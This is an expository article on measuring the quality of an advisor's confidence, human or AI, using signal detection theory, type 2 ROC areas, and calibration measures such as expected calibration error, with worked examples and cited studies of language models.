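# Discrimination and calibration: a signal detection account of how good an AI advisor is

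## Advice, confidence and signal detection theory

An advisor is a person or an AI system that gives someone a recommendation, and many advisors also state how confident they are. A radiologist calls a shadow on a scan "probably benign". A weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, answers a medical question and, if asked for a figure, gives its confidence as 90%. Steyvers and Peters (2025) point out in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* that language models increasingly do this sort of advisory work. The people they advise therefore have a practical interest in knowing how reliable such figures are.

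Confidence is the probability an advisor gives, in numbers or words, that its own recommendation is right. Accuracy is the share of its recommendations that are right. An accurate advisor can still have useless confidence. Confidence can fail in discrimination or calibration, and an advisor can have either quality without the other. An advisor discriminates well if it is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. It is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its results, so that 90% of the recommendations it gives with 90% confidence turn out right.

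Signal detection theory, a model of judgement under noise, is the usual tool for measuring such qualities separately. It gives one measure for how well a judge distinguishes two states of the world and another for how readily the judge reports one of them. Statisticians and psychologists gave the theory its modern form in the early 1950s. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) traces its central idea to the nineteenth-century psychologist Gustav Fechner, who treated the felt heaviness of a weight as a noisy measurement. If a person lifts an 18-gram weight and a 20-gram weight often enough, the lighter one will sometimes feel heavier. How often that happens shows how far apart the two sensations are on average.

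### One yes-or-no task

Someone reading medical scans has to say whether each lesion is malignant. Each scan gives them an impression of malignancy, which can be weak or strong. Malignant lesions tend to give stronger impressions than benign ones, but both vary, so a benign lesion sometimes looks more suspicious than a malignant one. In the simplest version of signal detection theory, the strengths of the impressions from each kind of lesion form a bell curve (a normal distribution), and the two curves overlap and have the same width.

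Because of the overlap, no rule gets every scan right. The reader has to pick a criterion, the level of evidence above which the answer is "malignant". Calling a malignant lesion malignant is a hit, and calling it benign is a miss. Calling a benign lesion malignant is a false alarm, and calling it benign is a correct rejection. The hit rate (the share of malignant lesions called malignant) and the false-alarm rate (the share of benign lesions called malignant) together summarize all four outcomes. A test needs both kinds of lesion, because a reader who always answers "malignant" has a perfect hit rate even if they can't tell malignant lesions from benign ones.

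The two rates yield the two measures:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the mean of a normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. If 84% of malignant lesions exceed the criterion, the criterion is about one standard deviation below the centre of the malignant curve. If 16% of benign lesions exceed it, the criterion is about one standard deviation above the centre of the benign curve. The centres are therefore about two standard deviations apart, and that distance is d' (pronounced d-prime). The other measure, c, is the position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between the two centres. It is negative for a reader who readily says "malignant" and positive for one who is reluctant to.

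Suppose three readers each see 100 malignant and 100 benign lesions.

| Reader | Hits | False alarms | Correct answers | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 98 | 50 | 148 of 200 (74%) | 2.05 | −1.03 |
| Neutral | 84 | 16 | 168 of 200 (84%) | 1.99 | 0 |
| Strict | 50 | 2 | 148 of 200 (74%) | 2.05 | +1.03 |

The neutral reader scores ten points higher than the others on percentage correct, but all three have the same d', apart from differences due to rounding to whole cases. They discriminate equally well but use different criteria. Wixted makes the same criticism of percentage correct, using the neutral and lenient readers' rates in a test of memory for faces.

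The problem gets worse when one state is rare. If only one lesion in ten is malignant and the three readers keep the same criteria, the lenient reader is right about 55% of the time, the neutral reader 84% and the strict reader 93%, although their ability to tell malignant lesions from benign ones has not changed. Someone who always answered "benign" without looking at a scan would be right 90% of the time.

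If a single reader moves the criterion from very strict to very lenient, plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each setting traces a curve called the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. All three readers in the table fall on almost exactly the same curve. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen malignant lesion leaves a stronger impression than a randomly chosen benign one. This area is about 0.92 for a d' of 2, and 0.5 for a reader who cannot tell the lesions apart. It also doesn't require the assumption that impressions follow two equally wide normal curves, which real data often violate.

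The right criterion depends on how harmful each kind of error is, and better discrimination does not settle that. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses ADNEX, a model that estimates before an operation the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often use a threshold of 10% for choosing the more extensive surgery, which means accepting up to nine such operations on benign tumours for every one on a malignant tumour. When asked for a reasonable threshold, clinicians from different countries gave answers from 5% to 40%.

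Language models also shift their criterion. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) had three models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508) classify thousands of sentences as positive or negative, spoken or written, and intact or missing a "the". Some prompts warned that one of the two answers carried a high risk. In every task GPT-5 required more evidence for the risky answer, with c below −0.6 when the warning concerned one answer and above +0.6 when it concerned the other. The other two models mostly shifted the same way, though less consistently. If a warning changes only a model's caution, d' should stay the same, and it showed no clear change in 23 of 27 comparisons. Among the exceptions, GPT-5's d' on the missing "the" task differed by as much as 41% between prompts, so caution and discrimination are not as separate in these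 models as they are in the theory.

### From judging the world to judging the answer

The discussion so far concerns lesions and sentences. A person who takes advice also wants to know whether each answer is right. The two states to distinguish are then "right answer" and "wrong answer", and the advisor's confidence is the evidence.

*Two types of ROC curves and definition of parameters* (Clarke, Birdsall and Tanner, 1959) distinguishes type 1 tasks from type 2 tasks. A type 1 task is to judge something about the world, such as whether a lesion is malignant. A type 2 task is to judge whether that judgement is right. These types are unrelated to the type I and type II errors of statistics textbooks. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) applies the four outcomes of signal detection theory to type 2 tasks. High confidence is a type 2 hit if the answer is right and a type 2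 false alarm if it is wrong. Low confidence is a type 2 miss if the answer is right and a type 2 correct rejection if it is wrong.

The theory can produce confidence from the impression that produced the answer. Evidence close to the criterion could easily have fallen on the other side, while evidence far from it could not. So let the neutral reader report high confidence whenever the impression lies more than one standard deviation from the criterion, in either direction. Over the same 200 scans the model predicts roughly these counts:

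| | High confidence | Low confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 100 | 68 | 168 |
| Wrong answers | 5 | 27 | 32 |

High-confidence answers are right about 95% of the time and low-confidence answers about 72%. The reader's confidence carries information that the bare answers lack.

A bolder reader might claim high confidence for any case at least half a standard deviation from the criterion. High confidence would then cover about 138 of the right answers and 13 of the wrong ones. The reader's eyesight, answers and ranking of the cases by certainty would not change. Only the boundary for "high confidence" would move, so that boundary is the type 2 counterpart of the criterion.

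If d' is calculated from the type 2 hit rate and false-alarm rate, it varies with the reader's willingness to sound sure, which is not supposed to affect it. The formula gives 1.30 for the cautious boundary and 1.12 for the bold one, although nothing else has changed.

Galvin and colleagues explained the reason in *Type 2 tasks in the theory of signal detectability* (2003). Right answers come from the large part of each bell curve on the correct side of the criterion, and wrong answers come from the tail on the other side. Neither part is itself a bell curve, so if the type 1 curves are normal and equally wide, the type 2 curves cannot be. Fleming and Lau therefore advise against the type 2 d', and researchers often use the area under a type 2 ROC curve (type 2 AUC) instead. This area is the chance that a right answer is given with more confidence than a wrong one.

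Type 1 and type 2 figures are easy to mix up because the same probability can be used for both. If ADNEX gives a tumour a 3% probability of malignancy, its confidence in the answer "benign" is 97%. When Van Calster and colleagues tested the model on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, the area under its ROC curve was 0.91. This type 1 result means that in 91% of pairs of one woman with a malignant tumour and one with a benign tumour, the model gave the higher probability of malignancy to the woman with the malignant tumour. A type 2 analysis of the same data would group the cases by whether the model's answer was right or wrong, instead of by malignant and benign, to test whether its more confident answers were right more often.

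The person who receives the advice also faces a detection problem, telling good advice from bad, and has their own d' and criterion.

### The same separation under other names

Several fields arrived at the distinction between discrimination and calibration, and each named it for itself.

| Field | Separating the cases | Matching numbers to results |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasting | resolution | reliability |
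| Psychology | metacognitive sensitivity | calibration, or metacognitive bias |
| Medicine | discrimination | calibration |

In *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), Murphy split the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0), into three parts: the uncertainty of the events themselves, the reliability of the forecasts and their resolution. According to Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* (2016), the split is now a standard method for checking forecasts. Meteorologists also use the term discrimination for a property closely related to resolution. *Attributes of Forecast Quality* treats the two as inverses. Resolution compares the weather that followed different forecasts, while discrimination compares the forecasts that preceded different weather.

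Psychologists' terms are type 2 because they come from research on metacognition, people's ability to monitor their own thinking. Medicine's terms are normally type 1, because the task is to separate patients who have a disease from those who don't. Computer scientists mostly share medicine's word "calibration" and often summarise it with the expected calibration error, an average gap between confidence and accuracy. Steyvers and Peters apply the psychologists' pair of terms to both language models and people.

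Some terms are easy to confuse across these literatures. Forecasters use "reliability" to mean calibration, but Fleming and Lau list it as a synonym for metacognitive sensitivity, which is nearly the opposite use. In medical papers, "sensitivity" alone means the hit rate. Metacognitive bias, the overall tendency to be confident, is a coarser measure than calibration. For example, an advisor might claim 60% confidence on half its cases and 100% on the other half, and be right 80% of the time on both. Its average confidence equals its accuracy, so it is neither overconfident nor underconfident overall, but it is miscalibrated at both confidence levels.

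### Four advisors

Four imaginary advisors make the distinction concrete. Each gives 100 recommendations, and each is right on 80 of them.

| Advisor | Stated confidence | Cases | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 100 | 80 |
| B | 99% | 80 | 80 |
| | 98% | 20 | 0 |
| C | 95% | 60 | 57 |
| | 57.5% | 40 | 23 |
| D | 99% | 60 | 57 |
| | 85% | 40 | 23 |

Advisor A says 80% every time. B says 99% when it is right and 98% when it is wrong. No real advisor is this consistent, but Servajean and Servajean imagine someone much like B, who gives 100% to every correct response and 99% to every incorrect one. C sorts its cases into two groups and is more confident about one than the other. D sorts its cases into the same two groups but gives each a higher percentage than C does.

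Accuracy cannot show which of the four is the best advisor, because all of them are 80% accurate. Someone new to B who takes 98% to mean 98% will act on all twenty of its mistakes. Someone who has kept B's record for a year will know that B says 98% when it is wrong, and will no longer act on its mistakes. A's 80% is exactly right, but it gives no hint about which twenty recommendations to reject. C and D differ only in their labels.

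## Discrimination: telling right recommendations from wrong ones

C and D sort their cases identically, so a measure of discrimination should give them the same score whatever percentages they attach. It should also give B full marks, because B never rates a wrong recommendation above a right one. The area under the type 2 ROC curve (type 2 AUC) behaves this way. Pick one of an advisor's right recommendations at random and one of its wrong ones. If R is the confidence of the first and W the confidence of the second, then

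AUC = P(R > W) + ½ P(R = W)

An area under the ROC curve of 0.5 means that confidence doesn't help pick out the mistakes, and an area of 1 means that every right recommendation has higher confidence than every wrong one. An area below 0.5 means that the advisor tends to be more confident when it is wrong. An area of 0 is as useful as an area of 1 to someone who knows to reverse the confidence ranking.

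### The curve for advisor C

To draw the curve, treat each confidence level in turn as a cut-off and accept every recommendation at or above it.

| Cut-off | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Type 2 hit rate | Type 2 false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 95% | 0 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 57 of 80 | 3 of 20 | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| 57.5% | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 1 | 1 |

The area is the region under the straight lines joining these points, with the hit rate on the vertical axis. Counting pairs of one right and one wrong recommendation gives the same number. C's 80 right and 20 wrong recommendations form 1,600 pairs. In 57 × 17 = 969 of them, the right one has 95% and the wrong one 57.5%. In 57 × 3 = 171 pairs both have 95%, and in 23 × 17 = 391 both have 57.5%. In the remaining 69 pairs, the right one has 57.5% and the wrong one 95%.

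AUC = (57×17 + ½(57×3 + 23×17)) / (80×20) = 1,250 / 1,600 = 0.78

All of A's pairs are ties, so A gets 0.5. B gets 1.0 even though its two labels are only a percentage point apart. D gets 0.78, the same as C.

The choice to give ties half credit matters here because more than a third of C's pairs are ties. The Goodman–Kruskal gamma, a measure long popular in memory research, excludes ties. For C it would be (969 − 69) / (969 + 69) = 0.87, on a scale from −1 to 1. Fleming and Lau advise against gamma because, in simulations, it changed with a person's general tendency to give high or low ratings.

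### Why relabelling leaves the area alone

The area stays the same when every confidence level x is replaced by f(x), where f is any strictly increasing function. If a pair has confidence r for the right recommendation and w for the wrong one, then f(r) is greater than, equal to or less than f(w) exactly when r is greater than, equal to or less than w. Each pair therefore keeps its score of 1, ½ or 0, and so does the average over all pairs, which is the area. D is C with 95% relabelled as 99% and 57.5% as 85%, so the two have the same area.

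The word "strictly" is needed because if C described both of its groups as "fairly sure", every pair would become a tie and the area would drop to 0.5. *Measuring metacognitive performance* describes the area as insensitive to a general preference for high or low ratings, but this holds only if the preference doesn't combine different degrees of certainty into one rating.

The same function must also apply to every case. Much of the software for correcting a model's confidence works roughly this way, and it does little for discrimination. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, found that such corrections rarely change how a model ranks cases. One common method, temperature scaling, can swap the order of two cases when there are three or more possible answers, because it rescales the model's scores for all the answers before turning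 them into probabilities.

### Bell curves and the slope of the z-ROC

A formula for the area becomes available if confidence follows normal curves. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, assume that it does once each confidence p is converted to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The conversion is strictly increasing, so it costs nothing. They give the right and wrong predictions curves of equal width whose centres are d standard deviations apart. The difference between a random right prediction and a random wrong one then has mean d and standard deviation √2, because the two variances add. It is positive with probability

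AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ, the inverse of z, gives the share of a standard normal curve below a value. A separation of 1 gives an area of 0.76 and a separation of 2 gives 0.92. C's 0.78 corresponds to a d of about 1.1.

This d separates right from wrong answers, whereas d' separates malignant from benign lesions. The formula is an assumption about the confidence reports and has to be checked against data. It doesn't follow from the yes-or-no model, in which Galvin and colleagues showed that the type 2 curves can't both be normal.

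Equal widths are a further assumption, and a plot can test that one. Let right recommendations have mean μR and standard deviation σR, and wrong ones μW and σW. A cut-off at k gives a hit rate of Φ((μR − k)/σR) and a false-alarm rate of Φ((μW − k)/σW). Applying z to both and eliminating k leaves a straight line, the z-ROC:

z(hit rate) = (μR − μW)/σR + (σW/σR) × z(false-alarm rate)

Its slope, s, is the spread of confidence among wrong recommendations divided by the spread among right ones. If a is the intercept, the area is Φ(a/√(1 + s²)), which reduces to the earlier formula when s is 1.

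Slopes differ between language models. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) asked four small open models trivia questions and measured each model's confidence as the average log-probability it assigned to the words of its answer. The slopes ran from 0.78 for Mistral to 1.18 for the base version of Llama 3, and the four models came in the same order on a second set of questions. The points lay almost exactly on straight lines, but this supports normal curves less than it might seem to, because both coordinates have to rise together anyway. The slopes also depend on how the answers are marked. Fixing an earlier automatic marker, which had wrongly failed many long-winded correct answers, raised Mistral's slope on the second set from 0.64 to 0.87.

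Cacioli interprets the slopes as a property of how each model represents right and wrong answers, but the shape of a curve can't establish that. Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, simulated observers whose evidence had unequal spreads, and others whose self-knowledge was better for one kind of answer than for the other. A model of either kind of observer fitted the other kind's data well.

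Whatever causes it, the slope matters to anyone who uses a strict cut-off. Two advisors might each give 1,000 recommendations, 800 of them right, and both have an area of 0.80, but one has a slope of 0.78 and the other 1.18, the lowest and highest in Cacioli's trivia results. The table shows how many of each advisor's right recommendations pass at cut-offs that admit the same number of wrong ones.

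| Wrong ones accepted | Right ones accepted, slope 0.78 | Right ones accepted, slope 1.18 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 200 | 237 of 800 | 105 of 800 |
| 20 of 200 | 422 of 800 | 333 of 800 |
| 100 of 200 | 686 of 800 | 723 of 800 |

The first advisor gives more than twice as much usable advice to someone who will act only on near-certain recommendations, but the second is slightly better for someone who wants to discard only the worst ones. The area under the ROC curve averages over all cut-offs, including ones that neither person would use.

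### Accuracy, and the ordinary ROC area

Discrimination can improve while an advisor gets worse. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, trained an image classifier that was right on 95.3% of 10,000 test pictures, with a type 2 AUC of 0.937. They then imagined a copy that also got 300 more pictures wrong, all of them among the original's least confident correct answers. Accuracy fell to 92.3% and the area rose to 0.981. The new mistakes sit at the bottom of the ranking, where mistakes are easiest to spot. Ding and colleagues conclude that the area misleads when it compares models that give different answers. It does if people take it as an overall grade. As a measure of how well confidence picks out whatever mistakes there are, 0.981 is correct. (In practice the area also tends to rise with skill at the task, which is why psychologists have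 tried to correct for skill.)

Li and Steyvers warn against confusing the type 2 area with a classifier's ordinary ROC area, the type 1 figure that compares sick people with healthy ones. The two areas differ even when they come from the same impressions. For the neutral scan reader, with a d' of 2, the ordinary area is 0.92, while the type 2 area is 0.80 when confidence is measured as distance from the criterion. The gap can be much larger. Suppose a screening model gives 10 sick patients a 90% probability of disease, 10 healthy patients 85%, and another 80 healthy patients 30%. Every sick patient gets a higher probability than every healthy one, so the ordinary area is 1.

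Suppose the model now answers "disease" if the probability it gives for disease is above 50% and "healthy" if it is below. It is wrong about the ten healthy patients at 85%, with 85% confidence, and right about the 80 patients at 30%, with only 70% confidence. Only the ten right answers about sick patients rank above the wrong ones in confidence, so the type 2 AUC is 10/90, or 0.11.

The example also shows a limit to the invariance proof. Relabelling the model's three probabilities of disease from 90%, 85% and 30% to 90%, 15% and 5% leaves the order of the patients and the ordinary area unchanged, but makes every answer right. The proof covers relabelling an advisor's confidence in answers it has already given, whereas relabelling the probability of disease can change the answers.

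### Accuracy after abstaining

Many systems use confidence to decide when to keep quiet. Computer scientists call this selective prediction: the system answers when its confidence clears a cut-off and otherwise passes the case to a person. The share of cases it answers is its coverage, and the error rate among those is its selective risk. For an advisor with overall accuracy p, a cut-off with type 2 hit rate H and false-alarm rate F gives

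coverage = pH + (1 − p)F

accuracy on the answered cases = pH / coverage

C's 95% cut-off gives a coverage of 0.8 × 0.7125 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 60% and an accuracy of 0.57/0.60 = 95%. Rabanser and Papernot compare such figures with a ceiling, the accuracy of an advisor that answers all the cases it gets right before any it gets wrong. With 80% accuracy overall, the ceiling is 100% up to a coverage of 80%, and after that it is 0.8 divided by the coverage. B's accuracy equals the ceiling, while A's is 80% at every coverage.

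Accuracy after abstaining depends on both discrimination and overall accuracy. When Cacioli had models decline the half of the trivia questions they were less confident about, the base version of Llama 3 went from 47.8% right to 74.0%, while Gemma 2, whose confidence discriminates less well, went from 62.7% to 80.1%. Llama gained more, but Gemma still ended up more accurate. This problem mostly disappears if two advisors are equally accurate. Ding and colleagues proved that one of two such advisors has the higher type 2 ROC curve everywhere exactly when it also has the better abstention curve everywhere. If the curves cross, summarizing them in a single number requires choosing how much weight to give each part.

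The usual summary is the area under the risk-coverage curve, which *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) computes by averaging the error rates of the most confident answer, the two most confident, and so on through the whole list. This puts great weight on mistakes near the top. In a list of 20 answers, a mistake in first place counts 72 times as much as one in last place. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, think this is too much. When they compared two methods on a standard set of small photographs, the usual summary ranked the method with lower accuracy and lower type 2 AUC above the other. The other method scored worse because it made a few confident mistakes on pictures that were ambiguous or mislabeled.

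Their alternative averages, over all levels of coverage, the share of all cases that the system both answers and gets wrong. First place then counts 20 times as much as last place in a list of 20. This measure has an exact link to the type 2 AUC:

average undetected error = (1 − AUC) × p(1 − p) + ½(1 − p)²

Lower scores are better. A scores 0.10, C scores 0.055 and B scores 0.02. An advisor that was right 90% of the time with no discrimination would score 0.05, a little better than C. The formula gives 0.0039 for Ding's classifier and 0.0043 for its degraded copy, so it correctly ranks the copy as worse.

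Traub and colleagues have the better general-purpose score, but such a score is for people who develop methods. A hospital that lets software report only the tenth of scans with the highest confidence scores should care a great deal about mistakes among those scans. It doesn't need an average across cut-offs, because it can measure the error rate at the one it uses.

### Where the area misleads

The type 2 AUC is undefined for an advisor that is right on all 100 of its cases, because there are no wrong recommendations to pair with the right ones and the false-alarm rate is 0/0. Reporting 1.0 would credit the advisor with an ability that nobody has tested. With one mistake in 100, the AUC is defined but depends entirely on where that case falls in the ranking. More generally, having few mistakes makes the estimate imprecise.

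A coarse scale understates a reader's discrimination. The neutral scan reader's area is 0.80 when the reader can report every degree of certainty. If the same reader can say only "high" or "low", the area drops to 0.73 with the cautious boundary for "high" and 0.70 with the bold one. With three levels, using both boundaries, it is 0.77. A scale with many levels may still be coarse in use. Cacioli cites work by Dai in which more than 78% of language models' answers on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three round numbers.

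The mix of cases can also inflate the area. Rahnev and Fleming (2019), in *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability*, imagine a test in which half the images are blank, so that people can only guess, and the other half are impossible to get wrong. With 100 images of each kind, the blank ones yield 50 right and 50 wrong answers, all with low confidence, and the obvious ones yield 100 right answers with high confidence. The area is (100×50 + ½×50×50) / (150×50) = 0.83, even though confidence does not distinguish right from wrong answers on the blank images and there are no wrong answers on the obvious ones.

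Milder mixtures have the same effect. Rahnev and Fleming reanalysed an experiment in which 31 people judged which of two displays contained a patch of higher contrast, while the procedure kept adjusting the difficulty. The average area was 0.034 higher across all contrasts than at each person's most frequent contrast alone, although d' did not differ significantly.

That extra area contaminates a psychologist's measure of introspection, but it may be useful to someone taking advice, because knowing that a case is hard is a good reason to seek a second opinion. It is less useful if the person could already see which cases were hard, such as when an image is blank.

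The area can also mislead people who bring only one kind of case. Suppose C's 60 cases at 95% are all geography questions and its 40 cases at 57.5% are all chemistry. C's area of 0.78 then comes entirely from its higher confidence on geography questions, which it gets right more often. A chemist who consults C hears 57.5% every time, so the area for chemistry questions alone is 0.5. Real models show a weaker form of this. For all four of Cacioli's models, confidence carried the least information about correctness on science and technology questions. On those questions, Gemma 2's confidence removed about 8% of the uncertainty about whether its answer was right, compared with 28% on pop culture questions.

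Pooling can also hide good discrimination. The screening model with the overall area of 0.11 has an area of 1 among its "disease" answers, where the right ones carry 90% and the wrong ones 85%. Its "healthy" answers are all correct but carry 70%. The overall area is low only because pooling ranks these correct answers below the wrong "disease" answers, even though the percentages aren't comparable across the two kinds of answer. Maniscalco and Lau describe how to draw a separate type 2 curve for each kind. A patient who has just been told "disease" would want to see the curve for "disease" answers.

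Combining results from models whose confidence scales differ can cause a similar distortion. In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), each of the five test rounds had its own temperature setting, so the area under an abstention curve pooled from all five can differ appreciably from the average of the five separate areas.

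## Calibration: matching stated confidence to accuracy

C and D have the same type 2 AUC, but a user can take only C's percentages literally. An advisor is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence x that it uses,

P(right | confidence = x) = x

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, add that stated confidence has to match accuracy over the long run. Calibration is a property of a set of recommendations. Whether a single recommendation made with 70% confidence turns out right or wrong, the outcome doesn't show that 70% was the wrong figure.

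### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram, which psychologists call a calibration curve, has stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of recommendations that were right on the vertical axis. Each confidence level is one point, and if the advisor is perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

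A has a single point on the diagonal, at 80%. C has two, at 57.5% and 95%. Both of D's points lie below the diagonal, one slightly (99% stated, 95% right) and one far below (85% stated, 57.5% right). B's points are at 0% and 100% right, one almost directly above the other because B's two labels differ by only one percentage point.

The diagram does not show how many cases each point stands for, and a point far from the diagonal may represent very few. *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments* (Baranski and Petrusic, 1994) therefore includes a second plot under each curve, showing how often people used each level of confidence.

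Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. Sort the N recommendations into groups of similar confidence. If group k has n_k members, then

ECE = Σ (n_k / N) × |accuracy in group k − average confidence in group k|

| Advisor | Share of cases × gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 × 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.98 | 0.204 |
| C | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.275 | 0.134 |

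B has the worst ECE of the four despite its perfect discrimination. A has a perfect ECE, even though its confidence doesn't show which advice to doubt. Any advisor that knows its overall accuracy can get a perfect ECE by stating that figure as its confidence every time. Someone who answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin can do it by always claiming 50%.

### Too confident overall, or the wrong slope

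The simplest summary of miscalibration is average confidence minus accuracy. It is 0 for A and C, +0.134 for D and +0.188 for B. The difference can also be 0 for a miscalibrated advisor, such as the one described earlier that claims 60% and 100% equally often and is right 80% of the time either way. That advisor's ECE is 0.20, and its curve is a horizontal line that crosses the diagonal. Raising or lowering all its percentages by the same amount would not help, because that would move the curve without changing its slope.

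People usually show both faults. Koriat and colleagues report that on general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, people are typically right about 60% of the time when they claim 70% confidence, about 75% of the time when they claim 90%, and about 80% of the time when they claim to be certain. All three results fall below the diagonal, so people are overconfident. Between the first two, accuracy rises by only 15 percentage points while confidence rises by 20, so the line is also too shallow.

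### Bins and small samples

An advisor that gives figures such as 83.7% may never use the same one twice, so calculating its ECE requires grouping similar figures into bins, and the result depends on the bins. With ten bins, each ten percentage points wide, B's 98% and 99% fall into the same bin. That bin has an average confidence of 98.8% and an accuracy of 80%, and B's ECE drops from 0.204 to 0.188. With a single bin, the advisor with the horizontal curve has a perfect ECE of 0.

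Wide bins can hide miscalibration, because merging two bins never raises the expected calibration error (ECE) and sometimes lowers it. If one bin is overconfident and the other underconfident, their gaps between confidence and accuracy at least partly cancel, and the ECE falls. Otherwise it stays the same.

Narrow bins have the opposite problem, since they can make a perfectly calibrated advisor look miscalibrated. If such an advisor makes ten recommendations at about 80%, it will often get seven or nine right instead of eight, and ECE counts either result as an error. The average size of this chance gap is roughly 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.10 for ten recommendations. Gaps in different bins do not cancel out, because ECE ignores their sign. If the advisor makes 100 recommendations, spread evenly over ten bins near 80%, its expected ECE is therefore about 0.10, not far below D's 0.134.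 With 10,000 recommendations in the same bins, it falls to 0.01.

Psychologists' older calibration score squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, and its bias is easier to work out. With N answers in total, chance adds an average of p(1 − p)/N for each confidence level p, regardless of how many answers were given at that level. A perfectly calibrated person who uses the levels 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% would score 0.0048 on average over 200 answers and 0.0014 over 680. Koriat and colleagues mention this problem in a footnote when they compare their scores, based on 680 answers, with those of twelve people trained by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff. The trained people averaged 0.005 on 200 answers each, about what a perfectly calibrated person would score.

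Budescu and Johnson (2011), in *A model-based approach for the analysis of the calibration of probability judgments*, argue that grouping judgments can mix up the effects of different variables and give unstable estimates. They estimate the probabilities from a statistical model instead. Someone who does use ECE can at least simulate a perfectly calibrated advisor with the same stated confidences, bins and number of cases, and calculate its ECE for comparison.

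### Calibrated on which cases?

Suppose A answers the same questions as C, 60 on geography and 40 on chemistry, and gets the same ones right. A's stated confidence of 80% matches its accuracy over the whole set. But A is right 95% of the time on geography, where it is underconfident by 15 points, and 57.5% of the time on chemistry, where it is overconfident by 22.5 points. C is calibrated on both subjects. A would therefore badly mislead a chemist and C would not, though both have an ECE of 0.

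Baranski and Petrusic found a much larger gap of this kind. They asked students which of two lines on a screen was nearer to or farther from a central marker, and how confident they were. In one very difficult pair, the lines were 296 and 300 pixels from the marker.

| Position of the farther line | Right | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 87.1% | 80.0% |
| Right | 25.5% | 77.9% |

People were mildly underconfident in one version. In the other, they experienced something like an illusion: they were wrong three times out of four, and the more confident they were, the more often they were wrong. Combined, the two versions look like ordinary overconfidence, with people right 56% of the time but claiming 79%.

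No advisor can be calibrated within every possible subgroup. One such subgroup is the cases it gets wrong, where it would be calibrated only if it had 0% confidence in each of its mistakes. The subgroups that matter are those a user can recognize before learning the answer, and these differ between users. *Calibration and the Expert Problem* considers someone who consults an expert about a single event, and suggests that any useful definition of calibration must include the person who receives the advice. In the chemist example, A's 80% is accurate for someone who knows nothing about the question, but inaccurate for someone who knows that it is about chemistry.

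### Calibration is not the criterion

Relabelling confidence doesn't change an advisor's discrimination, just as moving a criterion doesn't change d'. Calibration can therefore look like the "bias" half of signal detection theory. Cacioli (2026) comes close to this view in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, describing ECE as a mixture of sensitivity and a tendency to respond confidently or cautiously.

A type 1 criterion need not involve confidence. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked 44 open language models whether it was wise to use a tool in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. A rule scored how much closer to normal the tool would bring the room, with zero as the boundary between "no" and "yes". A model's sensitivity was how steeply its share of yes answers rose with this score, and its criterion was the score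 at which the fitted curve reached one half. Two releases of a Mistral model of the same size had criteria on opposite sides of zero, at +2.18 and −1.10.

Dong and colleagues also shifted the criterion in four models, with no significant change in sensitivity. They altered each model's internal activity while it ran, then trained the model to imitate the altered version. On other tests, accuracy rose for models that had acted too rarely and fell for those that had acted too often. Calibration does not apply to a yes or no given without a stated confidence, though such an answer still depends on a criterion.

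Someone with an extreme criterion can also be perfectly calibrated. Suppose a scan reader has a d' of 2 and says "malignant" only when an impression is more than one standard deviation above the midpoint between the two curves. If malignant and benign lesions are equally common, a lesion that gives an impression half a standard deviation above the midpoint has a 73% chance of being malignant. The reader still calls it benign, perhaps because surgery is dangerous, but can accurately report that this answer has a 27% chance of being right.

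The boundaries between confidence labels, such as the one between "low" and "high", correspond more closely to calibration, because moving them changes it. But where they should go depends on d', as a short derivation shows.

Let an unbiased reader put the criterion at the midpoint, and let the two kinds of lesion be equally common. Measured from the criterion in standard deviations, the malignant curve is centred at d'/2 and the benign curve at −d'/2. An impression at distance t on the malignant side gets the answer "malignant". At that point, the height of the benign curve divided by the height of the malignant curve is

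exp(−(t + d'/2)²/2) / exp(−(t − d'/2)²/2) = exp(−d't)

This ratio gives the odds that the answer is wrong, so

P(right | evidence at distance t from the criterion) = 1/(1 + exp(−d't))

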